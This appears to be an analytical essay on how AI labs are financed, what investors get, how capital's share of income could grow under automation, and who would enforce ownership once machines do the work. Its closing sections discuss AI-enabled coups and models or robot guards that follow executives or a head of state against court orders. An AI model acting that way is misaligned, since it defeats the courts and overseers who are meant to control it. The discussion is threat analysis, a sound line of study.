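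OpenAI already had a large shortfall in 2025, when it spent $34 billion against revenue of $13 billion, according to a Financial Times report relayed by Stan (2026) in *OpenAI spent $34bn last year as it lines up for an IPO*. A presentation to investors this July projected that it would use up $278 billion between 2026 and 2030. Even if OpenAI could spend the whole $130 billion on its balance sheet, that would cover only about half of what remained of the projected total. This autumn's estimate for 2026 is higher, so the July projection looks too low unless OpenAI has since cut its plans for later years.

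Anthropic is much closer to covering its costs from revenue. Adding its $9 billion of compute back to its operating result for the first half of 2026 gives a margin before compute of about 51 percent. Excluding share-based pay and the non-cash gifts raises this to about 65 percent. With revenue at October's annual rate of $81 billion, Anthropic would need $17 billion to $29 billion from other sources to pay the $70 billion due over the next 12 months. It would need revenue of $108 billion to $137 billion to cover the whole sum itself.

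Those numbers are rough. Anthropic could well buy more compute than it has committed to, and its margin may not hold. Its revenue rose 47 percent from the second quarter to the third, but rising computing costs turned an operating profit of $974 million into a loss of $567 million. For now, it can pay any shortfall out of savings, since the November share sale alone brought in about $105 billion. Ortutay, writing as the company priced its shares, expected Anthropic to run through its cash quickly if it could not raise more. The sale has put that off, but it does not cover the other $830 billion or so of commitments due after the first year.

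A fund like MGX would therefore have more bargaining power with OpenAI than with Anthropic. Anthropic can skip a funding round if it dislikes the terms, while OpenAI could do so only if it were fairly sure that the next round would go better.

### Companies that can pay with other people's clicks

Google and Meta fund AI largely from advertising. For them, R is the whole company's revenue, so they can train a model that earns nothing without having to justify it to outsiders. An independent lab that did the same would soon have to ask its investors for more money.

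In October 2026, Meta was looking to raise up to $95 billion from new shares, by far the most it had ever sought from a share sale. Perhaps advertising revenue no longer covers everything Meta wants to build, or perhaps it wanted a reserve while investors were still willing to pay. Either way, a company with a large, profitable business can build more slowly if investors offer bad terms. OpenAI is less able to do this because it already has $750 billion of computing on order and has no other business to fall back on.

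An AI lab with a bigger parent company can still need outside money, as SpaceX shows. Its satellite internet unit, Starlink, helped produce $2.4 billion of operating income in the third quarter, according to Gulf News' *SpaceX revenue surges 161% to $14.6 billion in Q3*. That would pay for about a seventh of what the company spent on AI infrastructure in the same three months. SpaceX as a whole earned $8.8 billion before interest, tax, depreciation and some other items, and its capital spending was $19.6 billion. That left it nearly $11 billion short for the quarter, so it needed outside money even though it reported a profit.

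SpaceX earns some of its revenue by renting data centres to its rivals Anthropic, Google and a smaller developer, Reflection AI. Money invested in Anthropic can therefore help pay for the machines on which xAI trains a competing model. Anthropic presumably accepts this because the machines it rents already exist, and it would have to wait for new ones.

### What a bigger budget cannot speed up

The chips that run large AI models need a special kind of fast memory, and SK Hynix, Samsung and Micron make nearly all of it. A new memory factory takes years to build. Suppose, with invented figures, that the three companies can make 10 million units this year and that two labs each have $2.5 billion to spend on memory. The price settles at $500, and each lab gets 5 million units. If investors then give both labs twice as much money, the price rises to $1,000 and each lab still gets 5 million units.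 The extra $5 billion from investors goes to the memory companies.

Money does help a lab that has more of it than its rival. If only one lab's budget doubles, the price rises to $750, and that lab gets two-thirds of the memory instead of half. A patron's money is therefore valuable to each lab, partly because the other lab has patrons too. Memory makers collect much of the benefit, and they could also choose to favor a particular customer. Micron now owns Anthropic shares, which gives it some reason to favor Anthropic in a shortage, though a higher bid from OpenAI might outweigh that.

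Shortages like this can end suddenly. In early December, The Information was advertising a report about unsold Nvidia servers and falling rental rates. If that continues, chip makers will lose some of the bargaining power that made them more useful partners than a bank. But even if there are spare servers, the buildings and power needed to run them may still be scarce.

Power is often the slower part. In busy regions a large data centre can wait years for a grid connection, because the utility has to build lines and substations and serve other applicants. Spending more can sometimes shorten the delay. SpaceX's computing capacity grew from 0.6 to 1.7 gigawatts in the year to September 2026, and xAI had earlier used gas turbines at its Memphis site to avoid waiting for the grid. But there are waiting lists for turbines too, and neighbours object to the noise and fumes.

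A government can also refuse permission altogether. Voters in Texas and Georgia, which both offer incentives for data centres, have just elected governors who vowed to stop new construction, Ortutay reports. That may be harder than it sounded in the campaign. If one of them succeeds, a lab that had planned to build in that state would have to start again elsewhere, with new land, a new permit and a new place in the queue for power.

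An investor that can supply electricity or a site with permission to build may get better terms than one that brings only cash. This favours governments and utilities over pension funds. Gulf states have some advantage because the same government can own the investment fund and approve the power plant.

### What investors receive

Investors mostly get a chance of a large return, and some have done very well. Of Anthropic's $80.7 billion net loss for the first half of 2026, $72.4 billion came from convertible notes, which are loans that the lender can exchange for shares. As Anthropic's shares became more valuable, so did the right to exchange the notes, and accounting rules required Anthropic to record the increase as a loss, even though no cash left the company. The noteholders gained the same $72.4 billion, at least on paper, and other shareholders will bear the cost when the notes turn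 into shares.

Buyers in the November offering also gained on the first day. Anthropic sold 956 million shares at $83, and they closed at $97.17, which made them worth about $13.6 billion more than the company received. Hindustan Times reports that the shares later fell below the offer price before recovering, so not every buyer kept that gain.

OpenAI's investors have recently been able to negotiate better terms. In September the company wanted $30 billion at a valuation of at least $1.4 trillion. By late October it was asking for about $20 billion at $1.25 trillion, which gives investors roughly 12 percent more shares per dollar. MGX and the Japanese technology investor SoftBank were among those who put in the first $11 billion or so in early November. A month later the round was still open, and OpenAI had given investors more time.

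OpenAI and Anthropic were raising money at the same time, which hurt OpenAI. An investor in both told the Financial Times, in a remark Dina quotes, that "they do not deserve to be within 20 per cent of one another." Once anybody with a brokerage account could buy Anthropic's shares, every fund OpenAI approached had an obvious alternative. OpenAI also has no rating from the major credit agencies, which makes it expensive to borrow the money instead.

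Investors seldom get much say over the lab. Holders of Anthropic's Class A shares "generally will not be able to affect the outcome of any matter" that goes to a stockholder vote, according to the filing quoted in Lichtenberg (2026), *Anthropic's dual-class share structure borrows ideas from Mark Zuckerberg, Elon Musk*. The founders own only about 10 percent of Anthropic, but selling more shares to outsiders can't reduce their majority of the general vote. Financial Express reports that each of the seven founders has one vote on how to use that majority. If most of them can't agree, the votes from their special share are split in the same proportions as the public shareholders' votes. The special share disappears if fewer than three founders remain in the arrangement for 90 days. The extra votes were meant to help insulate the founders from shareholder pressure, according to two unnamed people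 cited in The Information's *Anthropic Prepares Supervoting Power for Founders as it Readies for Mega-IPO*.

Investors who wanted to change Anthropic's board would also have to deal with its Long-Term Benefit Trust, which elects most of the directors. The trust has four trustees, including the former Federal Reserve chairman Ben Bernanke, and one empty seat. It can remove the directors it elects, but it can't dismiss the chief executive directly, as NDTV Profit's *Can An AI Trust Fire The CEO?* points out. It would need to appoint directors willing to do so. The trustees are supposed to have no financial stake in Anthropic, so a fund can't win them over by promising a higher share price.

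Founders at other AI companies have similar protection. Special shares give Mark Zuckerberg most of the votes at Meta, and give Larry Page and Sergey Brin most of the votes at Google's parent company, Alphabet, though they own only a small minority of the stock. OpenAI is different because a nonprofit foundation appoints its directors. When OpenAI's nonprofit board dismissed chief executive Sam Altman in November 2023, Microsoft, the company's largest investor, had no board seat. But Microsoft offered to hire Altman and OpenAI's staff, nearly all of whom threatened to leave, and Altman was back within days.

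OpenAI used to promise investors even less than it does now. When it set up a profit-making arm in 2019, it capped investors' returns, limiting the first investors to 100 times what they put in. It later published a notice telling investors to view an investment "in the spirit of a donation." In the same notice, OpenAI said it might be difficult to know what role money would play in a world with AGI, which it defines as AI systems that outperform people at most economically valuable work.

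It is hard to tell how literally anyone took this warning. A company has good legal reasons to tell investors that they may get nothing back, whatever it thinks will happen to money. The investors plainly expected a return. SoftBank agreed in 2025 to put in tens of billions of dollars but made a large part of that conditional on OpenAI changing its structure, and in October of that year OpenAI replaced the capped returns with ordinary shares. Investors demanded a bigger share of the profits despite the warning, and they got it while OpenAI still needed their money.

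### Whether giving up votes is a sign of weakness

Investors may lack votes because they were too weak to get them, or because they wanted something else more. Suppose the votes are worth $1 billion to investors, who mainly hope to sell their shares at a profit, and $5 billion to founders, who want to run the company as they see fit. Both sides do better if the founders keep the votes and give the investors a discount on their shares worth between $1 billion and $5 billion. Investors with a lot of bargaining power would get close to $5 billion, and weak ones not much more than $1 billion. The founders would hold the votes in either case, so an outsider couldn't tell from the votes alone how much bargaining power the investors had.

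The price is a better guide. Buyers of Anthropic's shares accepted a minority vote and still paid more than the $70 to $78 that the company had first proposed. Having fewer votes may have lowered the price they were willing to pay, but it did not stop them from buying. OpenAI's investors won a lower price, but Dina and Xataka link it to the company's spending and a fall in technology shares. Neither account reports that the investors used their stronger position to ask for board seats.

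Some investors do want votes. According to Lichtenberg, large investors have campaigned for years against giving founders special shares and have mostly lost. In 2025, 41 percent of companies going public in America had more than one class of stock, compared with about 10 percent over the previous 45 years. An investor that objects but buys anyway probably has little bargaining power, because it knows somebody else will take the shares if it refuses.

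Investors may not much mind going without votes, because it has not hurt them on average. The finance professor Jay Ritter found that technology companies that went public since 1980 with more than one share class beat comparable stocks by about 19 percentage points over their first three years, while those with a single class trailed by 2.4 points. This doesn't show that founder control makes companies more profitable, because founders of unusually promising companies may be the ones who can insist on it. An average over more than four decades is also weak evidence about a lab that hopes to replace most human work.

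The investment firm Baillie Gifford, which put about $1.5 billion into Anthropic before the share sale, seems to be interested mainly in returns. Peter Singlehurst, who runs its private-company investments, told reporters that he expects most of the value to go to whoever is at the frontier, and that Anthropic arguably has the best chance of staying there. An investor with that view would rather own shares in the leading lab than have a board seat at one that fell behind.

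Such an investor can also sell. If many do, the share price falls, and the lab must issue more shares to raise the same sum or pay its staff. That pressure can influence managers whom shareholders cannot vote out. It works best on a lab that is still short of money. A lab whose revenue had reached C/m could tolerate a low share price for much longer.

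## Whether money still buys output once machines do the work

Anyone who can pay the maker's price can buy a turbine, but hiring a brilliant engineer is harder. Jeff Bezos was already a billionaire when he founded the rocket company Blue Origin in 2000, two years before Elon Musk started SpaceX, but SpaceX has launched far more rockets. SpaceX also had money from investors and government contracts, but Bezos's fortune was not enough to put him ahead. Financiers who aren't engineers themselves often can't tell which engineers are good. The best engineers are also scarce, and many care more about a particular project than about pay.

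AI that replaced those engineers would remove most of the difficulty, since a financier could run copies of an AI engineer that already had a good record, and the copies would also work on dull projects. Competition between suppliers would push the price down. Some people conclude that money will buy results more directly than ever, while people with talent but no money will have little to sell. Today a gifted founder can make investors accept her terms because they can't do the work without her. Once AI can do that work, investors could fund hundreds of AI-run companies and keep all the shares.

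The argument is about capital in the wide sense, including factories and data centres, and is not advice to save cash. If machines do the work, producers need machines instead of people, so governments and companies lose a practical reason to look after people. That could happen even if a currency collapsed and wiped out everyone's savings.

The argument also holds only if somebody is willing to sell the AI labour. A fund that wants an engineer today can ask thousands of them, and each decides separately. AI engineers would be copies of a few models, and a few controllers would decide who could run them, so a patron would depend on those controllers instead of on human engineers. Even with $10 billion, it might be unable to hire a single copy of the best model. It could still run an open-weight model, which Goldstein and Salib put about six months behind, but a model that far behind may be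 of little use if progress has become very fast.

### How capital's share could approach 100 percent

If anyone could hire the machines, most income might go to the people who own them. In *Capital in the 22nd Century*, the economist Trammell and the podcast host Patel reach this conclusion by revisiting a 2013 book by the French economist Thomas Piketty. Piketty argued that wealth keeps concentrating unless something like a war interrupts it, because the rich save more and earn higher returns. Trammell and Patel think he was wrong about the past, because extra hammers are of little use without more workers to swing them. As capital accumulated, each additional unit earned less and wages rose. Robots would remove that limit by supplying the labor that extra capital needs.

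Economists often describe this with a production function that has a constant elasticity of substitution:

Y = [aK^ρ + (1 − a)L^ρ]^(1/ρ)

Y is output, K is capital, L is labour, and a is a number between 0 and 1 that sets capital's weight. The exponent ρ depends on how easily capital and labour can replace each other. The usual measure of this is the elasticity of substitution, σ, which equals 1/(1 − ρ). σ is the percentage by which firms increase capital per worker when wages rise by 1 percent relative to the cost of capital. If wages rise by 10 percent and firms increase equipment per worker by about 20 percent, σ is about 2.

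Suppose each input earns what one more unit of it would add to output. For capital, that is a(Y/K)^(1−ρ). Multiplying by K gives capital's total income, and the same steps give labour's. Dividing the first by the second leaves

capital income / labour income = [a/(1 − a)] × (K/L)^ρ

When σ is above 1, ρ is positive, so this ratio grows without limit as machines multiply. When σ is below 1, ρ is negative and the ratio shrinks towards zero. The table shows capital's share of income in an invented economy where a is one-third.

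| Units of capital per unit of labour | Capital's share if σ = 0.5 | Capital's share if σ = 1 | Capital's share if σ = 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 33% | 33% | 33% |
| 10 | 5% | 33% | 61% |
| 100 | 0.5% | 33% | 83% |
| 10,000 | 0.005% | 33% | 98% |

The past looks more like the first two columns of shares than the last. Trammell and Patel note that capital's share in rich countries has mostly stayed between 20 and 40 percent, and they cite a review of 2,419 estimates from 77 studies in which capital did not easily replace labour in the United States. They claim that AI would make the economy look like the last column, because a robot that can do a worker's job doesn't need the worker beside it.

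Those estimates may not be a good guide to σ after automation. *Simulating a Post-Automation Economy* (2026) warns that σ may not be a stable quantity, partly because it treats many different kinds of capital as one. A high σ also may not be necessary for capital's share to approach 100 percent. In the model in *Data-Driven Automation* (2026), the economy consists of many tasks, and machines take over more of them as they improve. When the tasks complement each other, the ones still left to people become relatively expensive, which props up labour's share. But machines take over tasks fast enough to outweigh this effect, so capital's share still tends to 100 percent.

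### Whether anyone would keep building machines

All of these results hold only if the stock of machines keeps growing. Albrecht (2026), in *Will AI Prove Piketty Right?*, finds it plausible that AI will raise capital's share but argues that the share need not reach 100 percent. People build another machine only if it earns enough to cover its loss of value and to compensate them for not spending the money now. If returns fall below that level, people stop adding machines and capital's share settles, perhaps at 70 or 80 percent.

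In the economy in the last column, whether people ever stop building machines depends on the hurdle. If one unit of capital and one of labour together produce one unit of output a year, an extra unit of capital earns 33 percent a year at the start and 13 percent once there are 100 units of capital per unit of labour. The return never falls below 11 percent, however many machines people build. People would therefore go on building forever if the hurdle were 8 percent, but if it were 15 percent they would stop at about 33 units of capital per unit of labour, when capital's share had reached 74 percent.

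Albrecht suggests that AI hardware could lose 30 percent of its value every year, mostly because better hardware makes it obsolete. Adding 3 percent for impatience means new hardware must return 33 percent a year to be worth building, so in this economy building would stop almost at once. He sees a tension in the case for a 100 percent share, since the fast progress that lets machines replace workers also makes last year's machines nearly worthless.

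But chips become obsolete because newer ones do the same work for less. If the price of computing fell by 30 percent a year, it would be about a sixth of today's price after five years. A 33 percent hurdle on that price would be less than 6 percent of today's price, well under the 11 percent floor. Obsolescence therefore seems less of an obstacle to building more machines than Albrecht suggests, though it is a serious problem for a patron whose fortune consists of older chips.

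The blogger Zvi, in *Dos Capital*, is impatient with this line of objection. If machines do every job better and more cheaply than people, he sees little point in asking how firms would substitute one for the other. That is fair about the end state, but Albrecht is mostly writing about the decades before it, when labour still earns something and patrons still have to decide what to own.

Income shares can also mislead about bargaining power. In the economy with σ = 2 and 100 units of capital per unit of labour, workers earn 17 percent of income, but output would fall by 31 percent if they all stopped working. Capital earns 83 percent, yet an owner of 1 percent of the machines who switched them off would cut output by less than 1 percent. A patron could get very rich in this economy and still be unable to threaten much damage to output unless most of the other owners joined in.

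### What large investors can do that small ones can't

The biggest investors would probably do better than other owners. Trammell and Patel report that private firms' share of American corporate capital rose from 8 percent in 2000 to 19 percent recently, and firms often grow fastest while still private. They point out that the sultan of Oman can invest directly in xAI, but an ordinary American retirement account could not. If a few people eventually owned nearly everything, firms would have little reason to pay to list their shares for everyone else.

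So far the trend has been for AI labs to sell shares to the public, as SpaceX and Anthropic both did in 2026. But earlier investors, such as Anthropic's noteholders, had already made much of the gain.

Large investors can also move their money. Factories that need no local workforce can be built almost anywhere, and fast growth makes leaving a country quicker. Trammell and Patel imagine an investor with equal amounts in two countries, one of which raises its taxes. The investor leaves the existing machines in place but reinvests all the profits in the other country. At an annual return of 5 percent, the investor has twice as much there as in the high-tax country after about a decade. At 100 percent, this takes no more than a year. A government that wanted to tax large investors heavily would have to persuade other governments to do the same, and each of them would gain by refusing.

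This is real bargaining power even if no particular machine is hard to replace. It depends on the patron being allowed to take the profits out and having a second country where it can buy equally good AI. Trammell and Patel think one country could attract enough capital to outgrow the rest of the world combined. Its patrons would then have nowhere comparable to go.

Zvi grants that the conclusion of Trammell and Patel's essay follows from its premises but thinks several of those premises go unstated. In his view, the argument requires humans to remain the main owners of capital and make sensible decisions about it, and requires somebody to respect their property claims however large those claims grow. Trammell and Patel present the essay as an exploration of what would follow if Piketty's model held in an automated world, and they do not set out to show that property rights would survive.

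### A large fortune and a fast-growing one

Even if everyone respects property, an old fortune can become unimportant because a new one outgrows it. Beren Millidge, an AI researcher, compares owners of today's capital to the landed aristocracy before the Industrial Revolution. Landowners had most of the wealth and ran the government, so they were ideally placed to profit when the new factories and railways needed enormous investment. Yet within 100 to 200 years they had lost their dominance. Some did well, such as the Duke of Bridgewater, whose canal carried coal from his own mines to Manchester, but most of the growth went to people who owned things that had barely existed before.

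Beren worries that if AIs own property alongside humans, humans would end up as the aristocrats. His reasoning also applies to patrons and controllers. Suppose a patron has 99 units of wealth growing by 20 percent a year, and a controller owns a firm worth 1 unit that doubles every year. After t years the patron has 99 × 1.2^t and the controller has 2^t. These are equal when t is ln(99)/ln(2/1.2), or about nine years. By then the patron is about five times as rich as at the start, but its share of their combined wealth has fallen from 99 percent to 50 percent.

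Now suppose the patron also owned 10 percent of the controller's firm from the beginning.

| Year | Patron's other wealth | Controller's firm | Patron's share of all wealth without a stake | Patron's share with 10% of the firm |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 99 | 1 | 99% | 99% |
| 5 | 246 | 32 | 89% | 90% |
| 9 | 511 | 512 | 50% | 55% |
| 15 | 1,525 | 32,768 | 4% | 14% |
| 20 | 3,795 | 1,048,576 | 0.4% | 10% |

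The stake keeps the patron ahead of the controller for only about five months longer. It matters far more in the long run, because the patron's share settles near 10 percent instead of falling toward zero. After 20 years, a stake that was worth a tenth of one unit at the start is worth about 28 times as much as everything else the patron owns. A patron who owned more than half of the firm would never fall behind.

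Buying such a stake may be expensive. If everyone could foresee ten years of doubling and could earn 20 percent elsewhere, the firm would sell at the outset for about 165 units, the present value of 1,024 units in ten years. A 10 percent stake would cost 16.5 units and earn the same 20 percent as the patron's other investments. The controller would be richer than the patron from the first day. A patron earns more than the ordinary return only if it buys before other investors expect the growth.

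The doubling may also stop early. If the firm's growth dropped to 20 percent after the fifth year, the patron would keep 89 percent of the wealth for good.

Beren doubts that incumbents could protect themselves by buying a little of everything. Most growth in such periods comes from new firms, which an index fund doesn't hold and outsiders may struggle to find. An investor may also charge too little because it knows less than the people it funds. A landowner who knew what a field could earn from wheat, but not what a cotton mill there would earn, charged something like the usual rent, and the mill owner kept the rest. A fund setting terms for a lab has the same problem if only the lab knows what its next model can do.

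Small losses of this kind compound. If the original owners lost 1 percent of their share each time a new generation of firms appeared, they would have lost half of it after 69 generations. If they lost 10 percent each time, it would take fewer than seven. Beren expects faster growth to shorten the time between generations.

Beren's comparison fits AI labs badly in one respect. He notes that many new industries began small, with founders who reinvested their profits and so kept most of the ownership. AI labs have needed so much outside money that, if Anthropic grew enormously, most of the gain would go to shareholders other than its founders. Those shareholders might still not have much influence, since Beren argues that investors have little practical control over managers who know the business better and care about it more.

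Whoever controls advanced AI could get rich even faster by owning the AI that everyone else rents. *Simulating a Post-Automation Economy* includes one result in which a foreign owner of AI collects enough income to buy a country's entire capital stock. This happens largely because the model treats the country as a closed economy, where the owner can spend its income only on domestic assets. When the model includes foreign trade, it produces a range instead of a single dramatic figure.

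### Owning what the machines run short of

A firm that doubles every year soon needs more electricity, metal or land than anyone is supplying. The σ = 0.5 column in the earlier table shows the effect on incomes if we read "electricity" in place of "labour". When the number of machines grows a hundredfold and the electricity supply stays the same, machine owners get 0.5 percent of income and electricity suppliers get 99.5 percent. The suppliers could also make a far stronger threat than the workers could with σ = 2, because cutting off all the power would stop all production.

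Machines and the things they need are both capital, so it matters a great deal which kind a patron owns. Trammell and Patel give the example of a typical American house, which costs about $411,000. The same money would buy more than 400 acres of pasture in Montana. The pasture could hold a solar farm or robot factory, but nobody would need the house to make chips. Automation could empty a fund's office blocks, while a fund of the same size that owned power stations could set its own prices.

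Natural resources earn only about 5 percent of the world's income, according to Trammell and Patel, and this share shows few signs of rising. They expect it to approach 100 percent only when technology nears its limits and solar panels and factories have filled the available space, which may take a long time. But the 5 percent figure is a world average, so an individual bottleneck can be very profitable for a few years without changing it, as memory chips have recently been for their makers.

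A bottleneck lasts only as long as the controller needs to get around it. Suppose the owner of a power station could charge a controller 10 units a year more than the station would otherwise earn, and the controller needs four years to build its own. The owner can collect at most 40 extra units before the controller leaves. If AI and robots cut the building time to one year, the owner can collect at most 10. Charging less might be wiser, since paying the full 10 gives the controller a strong reason to start building.

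Owners of chip factories could keep their bargaining power longer because the factories depend on so many suppliers. Suppose robots could put up the building in a month, but its most complicated machine took five years to develop. The controller would still have to wait five years, and until then the existing chip makers could charge a great deal. AI engineers might shorten the wait, but some of that time goes on running trials and waiting for the results, and extra engineers can't make a chemical process run faster.

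Land and ore are different again because nobody can manufacture more of them. But a controller rarely needs a particular piece of land, and Trammell and Patel mention international waters and outer space as places where machines might eventually work. For a metal, the controller could try lower-grade deposits, recycling or a redesign that uses something else. Each of these options limits what the mine's owner can charge. Over the long run, that limit is probably lowest for energy, because sunlight falls everywhere and robots could make solar panels.

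The owners of bottlenecks might do best early on, when AI has multiplied demand for their products but cannot yet build substitutes. A patron with only money could try to buy a bottleneck before then, though the price would be high if others had the same idea. While its advantage lasted, it could insist on shares in the controller's firm as payment for electricity. Those shares could outlast the advantage, provided the patron could make the controller honour them.

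### Saving up before the machines arrive

If wealth at the moment of automation decided who got the machines, people would try to be as rich as possible by then. Maresca (2025) models this race in *Strategic Wealth Accumulation Under Transformative AI Expectations*. In the model, AI replaces all human labour on an unknown date. The total amount of labour stays the same, but wages go to the households that control the AI workers instead of to human workers. Each household's allotment of AI workers is proportional to its wealth raised to a power, λ.

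If λ is 0, every household gets the same number of AI workers. If λ is 1, a household with twice the wealth gets twice as many. If two households own three-quarters and one-quarter of the wealth, they get 75 and 25 percent of the AI labour when λ is 1, and 90 and 10 percent when λ is 2. When λ is 4, the richer household gets almost 99 percent.

Saving therefore has an extra reward in the years before AI arrives, because each additional unit of capital earns its ordinary return and also entitles its owner to a slightly larger allotment of AI workers. The value of this extra allotment rises with λ, with the chance that AI arrives next year, and with the wages the AI workers will earn. Only capital counts toward the allotment, so a household that lends money to another demands a much higher interest rate to compensate for the AI workers it gives up.

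Maresca takes the likely arrival dates from the AI forecaster Ajeya Cotra and the forecasting site Metaculus, and assumes that productivity growth would jump from 1.8 to 30 percent a year.

| | One-year interest rate, Cotra's dates | One-year interest rate, Metaculus dates | Thirty-year interest rate, Cotra's dates | Thirty-year interest rate, Metaculus dates |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| λ = 0 | 3.05% | 3.07% | 7.21% | 5.66% |
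| λ = 1 | 9.85% | 16.34% | 12.22% | 12.47% |
| λ = 4 | 10.87% | 18.51% | 13.29% | 15.44% |

Most of the increase comes from raising λ from 0 to 1. Making wealth matter even more after that has little effect. The thirty-year rates are above 3 percent even when λ is 0, because people who expect to be much richer later have less reason to save now.

In the model, all households start with the same wealth and beliefs, so they all save more and end up with the same allotments as before, having consumed less in the meantime. Their extra saving pays for more machines, which lowers the return on each machine while interest rates stay high. Maresca calls this a form of prisoner's dilemma. He admits that the predicted saving is extreme, starting at around 80 percent of economic output.

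Real patrons have very unequal fortunes, so they might not cancel each other out exactly. If the mechanism works at all, it should still affect the terms they get today. Patrons who expected capital to bring them AI labour would accept a low return on shares and demand a high one on loans. A lab could then sell shares on excellent terms, because investors would be competing for a position in the future economy. Investors who believe capital will be powerful after automation would therefore have less bargaining power beforehand.

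Ordinary interest rates would not be a reliable test of this. Maresca points out that his dates for the arrival of advanced AI come from people who follow the field closely, while most households probably expect life to go on much as it has. If few savers expect the race, rates could stay low even if he is right about how those who do expect it would behave.

The larger problem for patrons is that Maresca's formula assumes a link between wealth and AI labour, when they most want to know whether that link would hold. He leaves open whether markets or politics would create it, and his model has no controller who could refuse to hand over AI workers. Setting λ to 0 doesn't represent such a refusal, because it gives every household an equal allotment. If a controller could choose who got the AI workers, a patron might do better to spend money now on influencing that choice than to build the largest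 fortune.

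## Who enforces ownership when machines can do the enforcing

Suppose MGX bought a stake in a lab early, and the lab has since become one of the most valuable companies in the world. Then the lab's executives move its best model into a new company that they own and stop answering MGX's letters, so MGX decides to sue.

### From a lawsuit to deputies at the gate

Most large American companies are registered in Delaware, where a specialist court hears disputes between companies and their shareholders. MGX would first look for evidence, using the limited right Delaware law gives shareholders to inspect a company's records. This helps only if someone at the company has kept honest records. MGX's lawyers would then ask a judge to order the executives to return the model. Most defendants obey such an order or settle before the judge issues it.

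If these executives refused, the judge could fine them for each day they failed to comply, or appoint an outsider, called a receiver, to run the company. The receiver would tell the company's banks to stop taking instructions from the executives. If the model was running in a data centre in Texas, a Texas court would have to recognise the Delaware order, and a sheriff would have to send deputies to the site. The deputies would need an engineer with the right passwords, and they would have to take somebody's word that the executives hadn't kept a copy of the model.

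| Stage | Who has to cooperate | What AI that follows the executives could change |
|---|---|---|
| Finding out what happened | Accountants, auditors and staff willing to talk | Fewer people see the records, so fewer can report a false one |
| Getting a court order | Lawyers, witnesses and a judge | Fewer employees could testify, but the judge doesn't work for the lab |
| Getting the executives to obey | Directors, managers and the company's own lawyers | Threats to resign matter less if AI can do the work |
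| Freezing the money | Bank employees | Very little, while the lab uses ordinary banks |
| Entering the site | Sheriff's deputies, and guards who let them in | Machines at the gate might not let them in |
| Taking over the model | Engineers with passwords | The model might go on following the executives |

Very few disputes reach the last two rows. People at each stage cooperate partly because they expect people at later stages to cooperate too. The company's lawyers advise the executives to obey because they expect the banks to obey, and the banks expect trouble from the authorities if they don't. The deputies therefore affect the outcome even in disputes where they are never called in.

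Courts can't enforce their own rulings. In 1832 the Supreme Court ruled that Georgia's laws had no force in Cherokee territory. Georgia ignored the ruling, President Andrew Jackson did not enforce it, and by the end of the decade the army had driven most of the Cherokee west. In 1957 the governor of Arkansas defied a federal court by keeping Black students out of a school in Little Rock. President Eisenhower sent soldiers to enforce the court's order, and the students entered the school.

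AI could prevent the enforcement of ownership either within a lab or within the state. A lab could use AI to replace its own accountants, guards and engineers, who today would probably obey a court order, but it could not replace the judge or the deputies, because they work for the state. Whoever runs the state could replace them, and then even a shareholder with a perfect case would have no one to enforce their claim.

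### Who defends a fortune

"Civil Oligarchies," a chapter in Winters's *Oligarchy* (2011), describes today's arrangement as a bargain that took centuries to complete. The rich had previously enforced their own claims to property. They gave up their weapons and submitted to the law, and in exchange the state took over defending their property as a right.

Winters, a political scientist, uses "oligarch" for anyone whose power comes from a concentrated fortune. The term covers many patrons but not a pension fund. In his account, force backs every property claim. All oligarchs aim to defend their wealth, so they differ in who supplies the force. According to a review in La Vie des idées, he sorts them by whether they can use violence themselves and whether they live under collective institutions or under fragmented and personal rule.

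| | The rich use force themselves | The rich are disarmed |
|---|---|---|
| Fragmented or personal rule | Warring oligarchy | Sultanistic oligarchy |
| Collective institutions | Ruling oligarchy | Civil oligarchy |

The United States is a civil oligarchy in this scheme. MGX doesn't need soldiers in Texas to protect its shares, because impersonal institutions would defend them as they would anyone else's. In a sultanistic oligarchy, one ruler controls the use of force and protects other people's fortunes as he sees fit. The rich can do very well under such a ruler, but they risk losing that protection if they quarrel with him.

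Replacing police and soldiers with machines could turn a civil oligarchy into a sultanistic one even if property law stayed the same. MGX's shares would be as safe as before if the machines followed the courts, and perhaps safer, since machines can't be bribed or intimidated. But if the machines followed a president personally, MGX would keep its shares only as long as the president allowed it.

A patron could try to go back to defending its own property by buying guard robots, but it would have to worry about whose instructions they followed. If the controller the patron feared had supplied their software, the robots would be no protection against it.

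A state strong enough to defend a fortune can also tax it, and Winters argues that the rich in civil oligarchies now put nearly all their political effort into protecting their income. In FORO's interview *Beyond Elites* (2025), he describes the lawyers, accountants and lobbyists they hire to do this, and cites estimates that $30 trillion to $40 trillion sits in secretive offshore accounts. These professionals are useful only against a government that follows its own rules, because a tax lawyer can find loopholes in a statute but not in a ruler's personal decision.

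The rich do have some influence over the state that defends them. In *Property and Political Power*, Claassen (2021) discusses how the French Revolution tried to separate private property from political power when it abolished feudalism, and follows Winters in concluding that the separation failed. On this view, countries that call themselves liberal democracies are still oligarchies. If so, the rich might ensure that enforcement machines obey the courts before anyone deploys them.

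But Winters also told FORO that the power of the rich depends on ordinary times, when institutions are stable and people with money know whom to call. In a war or an economic collapse, those connections stop working and leaders consider measures they would normally dismiss. Rapid automation of the economy and the army might well be such a crisis, so the rich could have the least influence just as governments decided who would control the machines.

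### When nobody has to agree to carry out an order

Forethought's *AI-Enabled Coups* (2025), a report by Tom Davidson, Lukas Finnveden and Rose Hadshar, begins with rulers' dependence on other people. Even dictators have so far needed large numbers of soldiers, some of whom may refuse an order, as well as officials to administer and workers to keep the economy going. This dependence spreads power through society, because anyone planning something illegal has to find enough people willing to help.

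AI that could do those jobs would end a leader's dependence on the people who do them. The leader could give an order knowing that the machines would carry it out, and could even replace the people who had helped at the start. Having backed the winner would therefore give patrons no hold over him.

In *Tom Davidson on AI-enabled Coups*, an AXRP podcast interview, Davidson says that soldiers' choices depend on what they expect other soldiers to do. Few want to be on the losing side of a fight with their colleagues. American military personnel are loyal to the Constitution and expect the same of their colleagues, so a president who wanted help with something plainly illegal would get very little. In the shareholder's chain of enforcement, people also cooperate because they expect others to.

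Robot soldiers would have no such expectations unless their designers gave them some. Davidson says that current law might allow designers to build them to follow the commander-in-chief. Forethought doesn't treat this as inevitable, and expects considerable pressure for military AI to obey the law. But leaders also have legitimate authority, so a designer could tell a system to follow both the law and the head of state without saying which comes first. That omission might not matter until the head of state gave an illegal order.

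Machines would also change what rulers need money for. Rulers have needed lenders partly because they have to pay soldiers every month. Robots need electricity and spare parts instead of wages. A financier would have less to offer a ruler who relied on robots, while the owner of a power station might have more.

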